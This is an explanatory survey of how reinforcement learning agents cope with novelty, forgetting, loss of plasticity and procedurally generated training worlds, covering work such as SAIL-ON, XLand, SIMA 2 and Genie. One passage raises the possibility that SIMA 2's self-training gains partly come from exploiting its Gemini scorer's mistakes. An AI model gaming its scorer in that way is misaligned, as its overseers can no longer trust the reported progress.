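SAIL-ON sorts changes into eight levels. The first three cover changes to a single object, another agent, or another agent's action. The next two cover changes to the relations and the interactions between several things. The last three cover changes to rules that apply to everything, changes to other agents' goals, and events that no agent caused. For the robot, a new trolley in the corridor belongs to the first level and a power cut to the last. None of the eight levels changes the robot's own reward, because the goals level covers only the goals of other agents.

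A change at any level can introduce a new class of thing, alter an attribute of a familiar class, or alter how things are represented. The programme's evaluators also graded changes as easy, medium or hard.

### Monopoly with a hidden change

One of SAIL-ON's test worlds was the board game Monopoly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that plays the game by explicit planning, and reports how it performed when independent evaluators tested it.

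Each trial consisted of 100 games against three fixed, hand-written opponents. The evaluators introduced a change in one of those games and kept it for the rest of the trial. A detection counted only if the agent had raised no false alarm before the change. The table compares the planner with the best result from any other team.

| Change | Difficulty | Detected, planner | Detected, best competitor | Games won, planner | Games won, best competitor |
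|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 76% | 64% |
| Attribute (e.g. rents, mortgage rate) | Easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute | Medium | 90% | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute | Hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
| Representation (e.g. order of properties) | Easy | 52% | 3% | 75% | 58% |
| Representation | Medium | 32% | 13% | 78% | 51% |
| Representation | Hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |
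| Class (e.g. new kinds of property or action) | Easy | 40% | 20% | 71% | 58% |
| Class | Medium | 47% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| Class | Hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |

The planner did better than its competitors almost everywhere, but lost to the best of them on hard class changes. Its win rate there was 29%, barely above the 25% that each of four equal players would get.

How often the planner detected a change was a poor guide to how well it coped. It detected 32% of the hard representation changes and still won 82% of its games, while it detected 48% of the hard class changes and won 29%. Win rates also depend on how the change affects the opponents. The planner won more games after a medium attribute change than before it, probably because the change hurt the fixed opponents more.

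The way the planner chooses its moves explains much of this pattern. It looks one move ahead and scores the resulting position as

value = assets + short-term rent + long-term rent + monopoly prospects

The short-term term covers expected rent over the next five turns, and the long-term term covers five circuits of the board. Longer plans would be of little use, since a single dice roll or opponent's purchase can overturn them. The last term estimates the rent from completing a colour set and halves it for every property the agent still lacks. If a full set would bring in 800 and the agent owns two of its three properties, the term is 800/2 = 400. If the evaluators enlarge the set to four properties, the agent lacks two and the term drops to 800/4 = 200. The agent doesn't have to learn anything to make this adjustment, because the set size is an input to the formula that it reads from the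 game.

The agent has to estimate other numbers, such as how often each face of a die comes up, which it does by counting rolls. If it starts with ten imaginary rolls of each face, and 30 of the next 60 real rolls are sixes, its estimate for a six rises from 17% to (10 + 30)/(60 + 60) = 33%. This changes the rents it expects.

The formula may have no way to represent a new class of property or action. The robot with no concept of a lift had the same kind of unawareness. This would explain the poor result on hard class changes, but it is a guess, because the evaluators did not tell the teams the details of the changes.

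Gopalakrishnan and colleagues argue that existing deep reinforcement learning agents for Monopoly would need retraining after a simple change of rent, but they didn't test this. The claim is plausible for a network that has seen only one set of rents. Such a network can store the consequences of those rents anywhere in its weights, so it can't be updated by correcting a single number.

### Deep networks and planners in Angry Birds

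*NovPhy* compares the two approaches in the game Angry Birds, where the player shoots birds from a slingshot at pigs. It includes one change to the game for each of SAIL-ON's levels. The researchers trained DQN on normal tasks and then gave it 40 changed ones in a row. One version stayed frozen, one kept learning, and one had an extra component for adapting to novelty. Datalab is a planning program that chooses among six hand-written strategies. The figures are success rates over the last 20 changed tasks. For the human players, they cover the last two of four tasks.

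| Change | People | DQN, frozen | DQN, learning | DQN with extra component | Datalab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object has a new colour | 95% | 65% | 66% | 79% | 37% |
| A fan blows sideways | 85% | 6% | 21% | 73% | 5% |
| An upward air current gets stronger | 78% | 7% | 13% | 56% | 3% |
| Round wooden blocks become magnetic | 69% | 10% | 24% | 75% | 10% |
| Slingshot moves to the other side | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
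| Gravity points upwards | 92% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| The air current pushes down instead of up | 78% | 7% | 9% | 45% | 8% |
| A storm follows the first shot | 76% | 27% | 21% | 21% | 13% |

Letting DQN keep learning helped only a little. Forty tasks are very few for an algorithm that needed 38 days of play per Atari game. After the storm, the version that kept learning did slightly worse than the frozen one. The extra component made far more difference, even though the DQN agents, unlike people, were told when the change occurred.

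Datalab's results show that planning alone does not protect an agent when the world changes. Datalab's strategies did not account for a fan or magnetism, whereas the Monopoly agent coped well because its formula contained the quantities that changed.

The zeros for the slingshot and gravity make the networks look weaker than they are. The DQN agents aimed with a ready-made trajectory calculator that assumed the normal slingshot and gravity, and they could not adjust it.

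### A recovery curve in numbers

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) is a tool for studying recovery more closely. At a chosen moment in training, it makes one of three kinds of change to a small grid world containing keys, doors and lava. A barrier makes the best route longer, for example by requiring two keys for a door instead of one. A shortcut makes the best route shorter. A delta keeps the route the same length but changes what the agent has to do, for example by making a different key open the door.

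In one example, an agent trained with PPO for 500,000 steps in a 6-by-6 grid with one door and two keys. Then the other key became the correct one, and the agent trained for another 500,000 steps. A random agent always scores zero on this task.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Score after the change without further learning, minus a random agent's score | 0.05 |
| One-shot performance | Score after learning from a single episode | 0.22 |
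| Adaptive efficiency | Steps until the score levels off | About 300,000 |
| Asymptotic performance | Final score, minus a random agent's score | 0.8 |

The agent's final level was 0.75 above its low point. It regained 0.17 of this (23%) with its first episode, then took about 300,000 steps to regain the rest. That is 60% of its training before the change, although the new task differs only in the colour of a key.

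Studies define "resilience" differently, so their values are not always comparable. In his later thesis, Balloch defines it as the best score before the change minus the score just after it, which means a high number is now bad. If this agent had scored 0.95 before the change, its resilience would be 0.90 under the new definition.

These measures also work poorly for shortcuts. An agent that never finds the shortcut keeps its old score, so it can look perfectly resilient.

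### What speeds up recovery

Balloch tested whether exploration methods designed for unchanging worlds also help after a change. He added ten of them to PPO, one at a time, and put the agents through five changes. When lava that had been safe became deadly, plain PPO needed 2.6 million steps to recover. Adding random noise to the network's weights cut this to about 1.0 million, and a bonus for visiting diverse states cut it to 0.9 million.

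A curiosity bonus that counts only changes caused by the agent's own actions raised the figure to 7.6 million. This restriction protects an agent from meaningless novelty such as the noisy television. Balloch suggests that it hurts here because the agent didn't cause the change in the world, so the bonus may lead it away from what it needs to investigate.

No method was best on every task. Noisy weights worked well when a key changed or a simulated walker's thighs grew longer, but poorly when the agent had to discover that lava had become safe. The averages include only runs that mastered both versions of a task, so they make every method look more reliable than it is.

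An agent with a world model could adapt by correcting the model and then practising inside it, but a neural network changes its predictions gradually. Balloch's WorldCloner agent instead models the world with a list of rules, each covering a range of situations. Suppose that, under one rule, driving forward moves the robot ahead from any position from 1 to 9 in a corridor. If the robot gets stuck at position 6 even once, WorldCloner splits the rule into one for positions 1 to 5 and another for 7 to 9, and adds a new rule for position 6. The policy is still a neural network, and it trains on a mixture of 60% real and 40% imagined experience.

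The table gives the number of steps each agent needed to get within 5% of its final level, averaged over three runs. DreamerV2 is the predecessor of DreamerV3.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Lava becomes safe | 139,000 | Never | 83,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

The two agents with a world model, DreamerV2 and WorldCloner, needed about half as many steps as PPO, or fewer, to recover from the new key and the deadly lava. DreamerV2 used far more computation, making 382 million policy updates after the key changed, compared with WorldCloner's 1.6 million.

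DreamerV2 did not discover that the lava had become safe, even after 2.5 million further steps. Its policy learns only from imagined experience, and in its model the lava was still deadly. The policy therefore kept to the old route, which still worked, and collected no evidence to correct the model. PPO and WorldCloner learn from real steps, and small random deviations eventually took them onto the lava.

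Unlike the other two, WorldCloner receives the types, colours and positions of objects directly from the grid world, and its rules refer to these. A robot with a camera would first have to extract them from its images, and a rule can't refer to a kind of object that nobody has defined.

Balloch also tried to make a later version of Dreamer adapt faster while keeping the neural network. His method, DOPS, selects different past experiences for training the world model and the policy, because the experiences most useful for training one are often of little use for the other. When a simulated walker's thighs became shorter, the agent using DOPS adapted about one and a half times as fast as one that sampled past experiences uniformly. An agent using an existing method, which favours rarely used and poorly predicted experiences, adapted just as fast as the one using DOPS.

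### A planner that learns only the missing step

The agent in *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) relies on planning and learns only when planning fails. It has to gather wood and rubber and make a pogo stick in a 12-by-12 grid world inspired by Minecraft. A conventional planner computes the steps from a hand-written description of what each action requires and achieves.

In one test, the world changes so that rubber can be extracted only from a new kind of tree, and only after the agent places a tap in front of it. The agent follows its plan and finds that trying to extract rubber doesn't have the expected effect. It then starts a reinforcement learner on the much smaller problem of reaching any situation from which the planner can complete the task. The learner gets a reward of 1,000 for reaching one, −350 for reaching a position where the goal is impossible, and −1 for every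 other step. While exploring, it favours new objects, new actions and the action that failed. Once it has a policy that works, the agent stores it and uses it whenever that step fails again.

Learning one part of the task instead of the whole task made adaptation much faster. When the crafting table caught fire and the agent had to fetch water, three versions of RAPid-Learn took about 4,400 to 8,600 steps to adapt. Two ordinary deep learners that started from a fully trained policy took 167,000 and 790,000 steps. With the new rubber tree, both failed to learn the task, while RAPid-Learn took roughly 30,000 steps and then succeeded in more than 90% of attempts.

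RAPid-Learn relies on the knowledge it starts with. Its sensors identify each object by type, including new ones, and it receives a list of new actions from the environment, so the hard part of unawareness is already solved. It also reacts only when a plan fails. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that it can't yet handle changes that leave the plan intact, so, like DreamerV2, it would miss a new shortcut.

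### Overwriting old skills

After an agent adapts to a change in its world, it may no longer be able to do what it did before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the network uses the same weights for different situations, which also lets it generalise.

Suppose the robot estimates the value of driving through a door as

value = w₁ × (door in view) + w₂ × (carpet on the floor)

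where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. In the old wing, which has carpet, doors are worth 10, and the network has learned w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 5. The robot then moves to a new wing with bare floors, where the doors lead nowhere and are worth 0. Training there lowers w₁ from 5 to 0 and doesn't touch w₂. The new wing's doors now have the right value, but the estimate for the old wing has fallen from 10 to 5, although nothing there has changed and the robot hasn't been back.

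In this example, the weights w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 10 are right for both wings, and the robot would find them if it trained on a mixture of old and new experience. DQN's replay memory provides such a mixture, but it holds only the last million moves. At 15 moves a second, that is about 18 and a half hours of experience, so a robot with that memory would have nothing left from last week.

A larger memory would postpone the problem, but it would also keep outdated experience for longer. After the locks change, a stored success with the yellow key is misleading, and replaying it slows down learning to use the blue key. The agent has to discard only the outdated moves, but the stored moves are not labeled as outdated or current.

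Balloch tried to make such selective changes easier for a simulated robot arm. He forced the world model to pass its information through units that each stood for a fixed concept, such as whether a bowl is present or an object is in the gripper. These units were right 92% of the time on average. When the task changed, the concepts relevant to the change shifted more than the others. The agent adapted faster than versions without labelled concepts when it had to grasp a different object, but not when only positions had changed, because none of the concepts described positions. People had to choose and label the concepts in advance, which limits the method in a world where things appear that they didn't list.

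Most of the recovery experiments don't measure forgetting. Balloch and colleagues note that continual-learning tests return to earlier tasks, whereas novelty-adaptation tests evaluate the agent only in the current world. A grid-world agent that recovers to 0.8 with the new key may or may not still be able to use the old one.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network that keeps learning for a long time can also become bad at learning new skills. This problem, called loss of plasticity, is different from forgetting, in which the network loses skills it has already learned.

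Dohare and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on long sequences of supervised and reinforcement learning tasks. They conclude that standard deep learning "does not work" when learning has to continue, meaning that deep networks eventually learn little better than shallow ones, which are far less able to build up complex features. This loss of plasticity appeared in many kinds of network and with many standard learning algorithms. It was often severe over many tasks but could be absent over a few, so an experiment with a single change, such as a swapped key, would probably miss it.

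Many units in the networks had become dormant, overcommitted or similar to one another. For example, a ReLU unit is dormant if its weighted sum is x − 2 and its input x always lies between 0 and 1, because the sum is then always negative and the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to the unit's weights leave the output at zero, so the learning algorithm does not change them, and the unit keeps outputting zero unless its inputs change. Units that have become copies of each other also waste capacity, since two of them detect no more than one would.

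A new network begins with varied random weights, and ordinary training uses up that variety without replacing it. Dohare and colleagues introduce continual backpropagation, which restores a little of the variety throughout training. It estimates how much each unit contributes to the units that follow by multiplying the average strength of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights. For example, a unit with an average output of 0.01 and outgoing weights totaling 2 contributes about 0.02, while one with an output of 1.5 and outgoing weights totaling 0.8 contributes 1.2. The method regularly resets a few of the least useful units, giving them random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero so that they don't disturb the network before they have learned something. New units are protected from resets for a period, because their zero outgoing weights would otherwise make them the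 first to be reset again.

The resets can be rare. If the method replaced units at a rate of one in 10,000 per update, it would reset one unit in a 512-unit layer like DQN's about every 20 updates.

With continual backpropagation, the networks kept their plasticity for as long as anyone has run them, and apparently would keep it indefinitely. An older method called Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks all the weights slightly and adds random noise, also worked. Dohare and colleagues infer that loss of plasticity is not an inherent defect of deep networks, and these results are strong evidence for that.

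Later evidence is mixed. The ReLU network that Lewandowski and colleagues tested in 2025 stopped adapting, even though its objective rewarded endless learning. Cursor Tab, the code-suggestion tool that Behdin and colleagues discussed in 2026, shows that a company can keep a policy learning in daily use. It doesn't show how well the network retains old skills or how long it could keep learning without starting over.

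### How curable is forgetting?

In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton says that forgetting is entirely curable. He co-founded Oak Lab and co-wrote the work on continual backpropagation, so he has a stake in this, but some of the evidence supports him. A Q-table keeps its values for rooms the agent isn't visiting, and the network with two weights retained what it had learned about both wings once it trained on both. Forgetting therefore comes from how networks are usually trained, not from learning itself.

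The success of continual backpropagation supports the claim that networks can stay able to learn, but doesn't establish that they remember what they have learned. The two aims can conflict. A unit that responds only to a fire alarm may contribute almost nothing for years, which makes it a candidate for a reset. If it is reset, the robot could fail to respond to the next alarm.

Sutton's own big world hypothesis also limits any cure. An agent too small for its world has to overwrite something, and at best it overwrites what it will need least. "Curable" can then only mean that the agent loses nothing it had room for and would have been better off keeping. To test that, researchers would have to take one agent with limited memory and raw camera images through a long series of unannounced changes, and keep returning it to earlier situations. The Monopoly trials had only one unannounced change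 per series, the grid worlds were small, and the recovery tests seldom returned the agent to earlier situations.

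## Experiments that train one agent in many worlds

An agent that begins to learn only after its world has changed may fail many times before it recovers. Another strategy is to train it beforehand in so many different worlds that the next one resembles something it already knows. The delivery robot would practise in thousands of simulated buildings, with varied doors and floors, before driving through the real one.

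### How many levels are enough

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured how much variety an agent needs in training. They created CoinRun, the platform game in which other researchers later moved the coin. A program generates each level from a number and can produce about four billion levels. They used PPO to train separate agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and another agent on a new level every game, about two million in total. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. They then froze the agents and tested them on new levels.

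The table shows the share of levels solved by two kinds of network, DQN's three-layer design and the deeper one from IMPALA.

| Training levels | DQN's design, training | DQN's design, new levels | Deeper, training | Deeper, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| No limit | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

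The deeper network needed about 4,000 levels to narrow the gap to 2 percentage points, and DQN's design needed 16,000. The agent needed far more levels in mazes, where it sees only the nearby squares and has to remember where it has been. The gap was still 12 points with 16,000 mazes and closed at about 128,000.

A rough calculation suggests why training on a few thousand levels can prepare an agent for billions. Suppose a certain arrangement of pits and monsters appears in one level in 1,000. The chance that a training set lacks it is 90% with 100 levels, but about 1 in 22,000 with 10,000 levels. An agent that can handle all the common arrangements can also handle new combinations of them. But extra levels don't help with an arrangement that the generator never produces, as the moved coin showed.

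Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test with Procgen, a set of 16 games in the style of Atari. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, roughly as an Atari game presents them. These agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be learning the game, but shuffling the levels revealed that they had learned almost nothing of general use.

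Larger networks also did better on new levels in Procgen, and DQN's small network design almost completely failed to learn from such varied levels. Some of the brittleness of early Atari agents may therefore come from small networks and repetitive games rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### XLand: new goals as well as new maps

Every CoinRun level has the same goal. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) varied the goals and the other players as well as the worlds. In their XLand, a program assembles simulated 3D worlds from tiles, ramps and coloured objects. The agent sees an image from its own position and receives its goal as a formula, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see the opponent". An episode lasts two minutes, or 900 steps, and the agent earns 1 point for every step in which the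 formula is true. It doesn't observe its reward, so it has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded.

The researchers count more than 10^16 possible layouts for a world of 9 by 9 tiles, and more than 10^37 two-player games that the formulas can define. The controls, physics and available parts are always the same.

Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so the training program tests each task before using it. The program runs the agent on the task ten times and compares its scores with those of a policy that acts at random. The task qualifies if the random policy scores low and the agent reliably beats it but seldom scores high. For example, the program might require a lead of 2 points in all ten games and reject any task in which the agent ever scores above 450. As the agent improves, easy tasks stop qualifying and harder ones start to qualify. Without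 this selection, the agent's performance on its weaker tasks fell by about 65%.

Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents. Each later generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one. The first two generations earned reward for reaching a goal and then for undoing it, which made them handle objects more.

A score of 300 may be excellent in one task and poor in another, so an average of raw scores would mean little. Stooke and colleagues divide each score by an estimate of the best achievable score on that task, based on the strongest mixture of agents trained so far. They then sort the tasks from worst to best and compare agents at every percentile up to the median. An agent counts as better only if it is at least as good at all these percentiles and better at one or more.

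Suppose agent A scores 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 on five tasks, and agent B scores 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.95 and 0.95. Both average 0.64, but A counts as better because B fails one task completely and leads only on scores above the median, which the measure ignores. If B's middle score were 0.8, neither would count as better. This measure makes it harder for a good average to hide a total failure, the way KataGo's rating hid one.

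### What the XLand agent could and couldn't do

The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the held-out test tasks, and Stooke and colleagues found that the others were impossible even for a person. A task counted even if the agent earned reward on only one step out of 900, so its scores are more informative. It reached at least 82% of the reference score on nine-tenths of the games. The reference score comes from other trained agents, so it doesn't show how close the agent came to perfect play.

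The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agent averaged 585 out of a possible 900 points on these tasks. It also coped when they changed its goal in the middle of a game, which had never happened in training.

One of the hand-written worlds had a pyramid on an upper floor and no ramp, a situation the training generator could not produce. The agent threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, then froze the slab with a gadget and walked up. Stooke and colleagues say that it may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may have learned to move things around when it didn't know what to do. Either habit would be useful in an unfamiliar place. However, this is one selected case, and the agent failed at tasks that needed several ramps.

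The agent also failed when a chasm lay between it and its goal. It fell in and stayed there, having never trained in a place with no way out. In another task, it had to lead a player that was following it onto a particular floor, but it never discovered that it could lead the player.

After another 100 million steps of training on that last task, the agent succeeded consistently. Across a range of hand-written tasks, such extra training raised its score from 39% to 77% of the maximum, while a new agent without the earlier broad training reached 9% after the same number of steps. The extra steps took about 30 minutes of computing, but they amount to five months of play at the speed of the game, which would be a long time for a robot to practise one task.

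### The Adaptive Agent: learning within minutes of play

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the Adaptive Agents Team at DeepMind (2023) trained an agent that adapts without any change to its weights. The team extended XLand with rules that the agent may have to discover. For example, when a yellow sphere comes close to a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear.

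The agent plays each task several times in a row. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the objects return to their starting places but the agent keeps its memory. In training, the agent got one to six trials before the program cleared its memory and set another task. The memory is a transformer, which at every step has access to a stretch of earlier observations, actions and rewards. Simpler recurrent networks, which compress the past into a single running summary, could not adapt in these tasks.

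An example shows why training would produce an agent that experiments. Suppose only one of three pairs of objects yields the cube that earns the reward, and the agent has six trials in which to try one pair each. If it picks a pair at random each time, it succeeds in two trials on average. If it remembers what failed and repeats what worked, it succeeds in five on average. Since the right pair differs from task to task, the weights can't store the answer. The learning algorithm can raise the reward only by favouring weights that make the agent search systematically and use the results. The same policy did best in the guessing game with the shirt and the coat.

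In a human study, the agent adapted to new hand-written tasks on about the same timescale as trained players. Six trials take at most four minutes, or 1,800 steps. The agent that had to learn about a different key in a small grid world needed about 300,000 steps, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

The agent's speed depended on very long training. The first phase alone, in which it partly imitated a smaller agent, lasted four billion steps, or about 17 years of play. That may not be an unfair advantage over people, who also bring many years of experience to a new game. But people remember the game the next day, while the Adaptive Agent loses what it has learned when its memory is cleared. A robot of this kind would have to discover the lift again each time. To keep the knowledge permanently, it would have to change its weights, which brings back the problem of forgetting.

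### Choosing what to practise

The Adaptive Agents Team used a filter much like XLand's, but compared the agent with a policy that does nothing. They combined it with prioritised level replay, which keeps an archive of the tasks where the agent seems to have the most room for improvement, called regret. The method uses regret from the last trial only, so a task that the agent can work out in a few attempts doesn't count as unsolved. Nobody knows the best possible return for most tasks, so the method estimates regret from quantities such as the agent's prediction errors. Both techniques made learning considerably faster and better.

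Other methods measure learning progress, the change in the agent's results over time. Stooke and colleagues suggest that an older copy of the agent could replace the random policy in their filter, which would show whether the agent has recently improved at a task.

The table applies three simple rules to tasks that the delivery robot might practise. The difficulty rule accepts success rates between 5% and 95%. The progress rule accepts tasks where success has risen. The third rule uses a model trained on human writing to pick tasks worth learning, and the model's answers in the table are guesses.

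| Task | Success last week | Success now | Difficulty | Progress | Judged interesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the next room | 100% | 100% | No | No | No |
| Find a misplaced parcel | 20% | 45% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pass a door that locks at random | 50% | 50% | Yes | No | No |
| Touch every seventh floor tile | 10% | 40% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Call the lift | 0% | 0% | No | No | Yes |

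The random door poses the same problem as the noisy television, and a rule based on a rough estimate of regret might also select it. A rule based on learning progress avoids this problem but still wastes time on floor tiles. Neither rule would pick the lift, because the robot has never succeeded with it. A model trained on text about buildings could suggest the lift and break the task into easier steps, such as driving up to the call button.

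This third approach is the newest. SIMA 2, an agent for 3D games, practises tasks that a pretrained model proposes. The SIMA 2 report cites OMNI-EPIC, which generates worlds as computer code and uses a model of what people find interesting.

### SIMA 2 in games it had not played

In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) trained a small version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to play commercial games from the screen with a virtual keyboard and mouse. Gemini had already learned from huge amounts of text and images. Reward plays a much smaller part than in DQN or XLand.

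| Part of SIMA 2 | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Recognising objects, reading menus, understanding instructions | Gemini's pretraining |
| Turning instructions into keystrokes and mouse movements | Mostly recordings of people playing |
| Reasoning and talking during play | Examples that a larger Gemini model annotated |
| Completing tasks more reliably | Reinforcement learning in the training games |
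| Practice tasks and rewards in a new game | Other Gemini models |

With pretraining alone and no training on games, the small Gemini model completed only 3.2% of a set of automatically checked tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro completed only 7%. SIMA 2 came close to experienced human players in the games it had trained on. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from recordings and how much came from reward.

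The training also caused some forgetting, even though the team mixed in Gemini's usual data to prevent it. SIMA 2 scored 15% lower than the original model on competition mathematics, 20% lower on hard science questions and 8% lower on programming.

The team then tested SIMA 2 on two games left out of its game training, Minecraft and ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in 2024. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, whereas its predecessor completed tasks in two. On their first attempt, people who had played other video games but not these succeeded in about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team writes that the agent is approaching this level, but warns against reading too much into the comparison because people often ran out of time, while the agent tended to explore badly.

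"Unseen" has a weaker meaning here than in CoinRun. Gemini's training data contain a great deal about Minecraft, and the team chose the game partly to see whether SIMA 2 could use that knowledge. ASKA is the better test because it is recent, though campfires and axes are familiar from other games.

In a third game, The Gunk, the player cleans up slime with a suction tool unlike anything in the training games. SIMA 2 used the on-screen words "absorb" and "hold" to infer that it had to hold down the mouse button, so it did not need a long search to find the action. A person gave the agent instructions throughout, so it did not have to decide what to do next.

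### Self-improvement without a game score

ASKA doesn't give SIMA 2 a reward for following instructions, so the SIMA Team also used Gemini to provide one. One Gemini model proposes a task that looks achievable. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model rates a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its rated attempts, and the cycle repeats.

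SIMA 2 at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of the tasks on a fixed list in ASKA. After several rounds of training, it passed the success threshold on all of them, and its average rating was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. But the same Gemini-based scorer supplied both the training reward and these ratings, so part of the rise could come from exploiting the scorer's mistakes. The team had checked the scorer's rubric against human preferences on only a small set of videos.

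Progress in the game itself is better evidence. When people directed the agent through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings, the self-trained version got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour. The agent had at first failed to use the crafting menu, but it learned to after the task setter concentrated on that skill. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), the announcement of the agent, reports that the self-training needed no further human demonstrations. It also says that the agent still has trouble with long tasks and precise control, and that its memory is short.

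### Worlds that a neural network generates

XLand's designers had to program every tile and rule. Genie, a series of models from Google DeepMind, generates a world as a stream of images that respond to the user's key presses, so no one has to program the map or the physics. Unlike DreamerV3's world model, Genie is separate from the agent. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that Genie 2 kept a world consistent for up to a minute and could redraw places that had gone out of view. According to *Genie 3*, NeurIPS's summary of a conference talk, the next version generates 24 images a second and keeps a world consistent for several minutes.

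Genie generates a world but no reward. TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* reports that Genie 3 had no information about the goals Google gave its SIMA agent. The SIMA Team therefore combined Genie 3 with the Gemini scorer. SIMA 2 practised finding things in generated towns, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop, and the team tested it in generated countryside. Its ratings rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the countryside tasks. This first result is encouraging, but the tasks mainly involved navigation and the ratings again came from Gemini.

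Genie 4 followed in October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes it as the company's most realistic and interactive world model yet. Users can add characters or change the weather while a world is running. Google DeepMind says agents like SIMA could learn new skills in such worlds in the future, but does not claim to have achieved this yet. In an early robotics experiment, a Gemini model writes a plan step by step and Genie 4 renders a robot carrying it out. This tests the simulation more than any learned policy.

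The model's errors matter more for training than for entertainment. Objects and visual details can drift, especially in long sessions or when the user moves around, and interactions among several agents are still hard to simulate. If a door sometimes disappears while the robot is facing the other way, the robot could learn that doors disappear. A session also lasts only about a minute, so for now Genie 4 is better suited to practising short skills than whole jobs such as building the shelter in ASKA, which took up to an hour.

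### Can a generator prepare an agent for what it leaves out?

A generator can produce only what its makers programmed or what its training data support. XLand's second version has more than 10^40 tasks, but they are all combinations of a fixed set of parts, much as Go positions are combinations of stones. The chasm shows how gaps in what a generator produces can hurt an agent's performance. Cobbe and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Justesen and colleagues, in which an agent's success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator had produced its training levels.

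The usual reply is that the generator only needs to produce enough variety that new situations resemble old ones closely enough for the agent's habits to work. Suppose the robot's practice buildings contain doors that depend on buttons, timers and the movements of other robots, but no lifts. The robot could still learn to look for whatever a blocked door depends on, which would help it with its first lift. The Adaptive Agent's training on tasks with hidden rules teaches a habit of this kind, and the XLand agent's improvised ramp suggests that such habits can work in situations the generator did not produce.

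The reply is convincing where an agent can learn what it needs through familiar actions and recover from mistakes. It is much weaker for the chasm, where the agent can't try again after its first experiment. It doesn't help with the moved coin either, because nothing in training gave the agent a reason to change its habit. Pretrained models cover much more, since Gemini contains information about lifts that no game designer had to supply, but they don't cover a machine that nobody has yet described or filmed.

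A large test set can also be misleading. XLand's thousands of generated test tasks share most of the generator's omissions, and the 42 hand-written tasks exposed the chasm. A more direct test of the coverage argument would remove one mechanism from training, such as everything that moves between floors. Researchers could then widen the rest of the training in steps, as with CoinRun's levels, and measure whether agents get better at the missing mechanism.

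## Minecraft: single runs, and the dispute over starting from human knowledge

Researchers have used Minecraft to test three other kinds of preparation for an agent: its own play, recordings of people playing, and the text used to train a language model.

Every new Minecraft world is randomly generated and practically endless. Players break and place blocks, and turn what they collect into tools. To get a diamond, a player makes a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and an iron pickaxe to mine diamond ore. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Killing the Ender Dragon, the closest thing the game has to an ending, requires similar early steps and then travel through two other dimensions, the Nether and the End.

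### Dreamer: learning from its own play

DreamerV3, whose Atari scores were among the best, started Minecraft with random weights and no recordings of human play. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. *Nature* published the paper in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

The agent first learns a world model from its stored play. An encoder compresses each observation into a short code, z, and another network keeps a running memory, h, of earlier codes and actions. The model uses h alone to predict the next code, and h and z together to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the original observation. Training reduces the errors in all these predictions and also pushes the encoder towards codes that are easier to predict. The model draws each code from a probability distribution,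 so it can represent chance events, such as wheels sometimes slipping on a floor, which MuZero's model could not.

The policy then trains entirely on sequences that the world model generates, which the researchers call imagined. Each one starts from a moment in the stored play. The policy picks an action, the model supplies a reward and a next code, and this repeats for about 15 steps. That is less than a second of Minecraft, so a further network, the critic, estimates the reward still to come. The return for each imagined step is

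R = r + γ [(1 − λ) v + λ R′]

where r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate for the next situation, and R′ is the return computed from the following imagined step. Dreamer uses γ = 0.997 and λ = 0.95. Suppose an imagined action produces a stick, which is worth a reward of 1, and that v is 4 and R′ is 5. Then R = 1 + 0.997 × (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 5), or about 5.9. If the critic had expected 5.2 before the action, the action turned out better than expected, and training makes it more likely.

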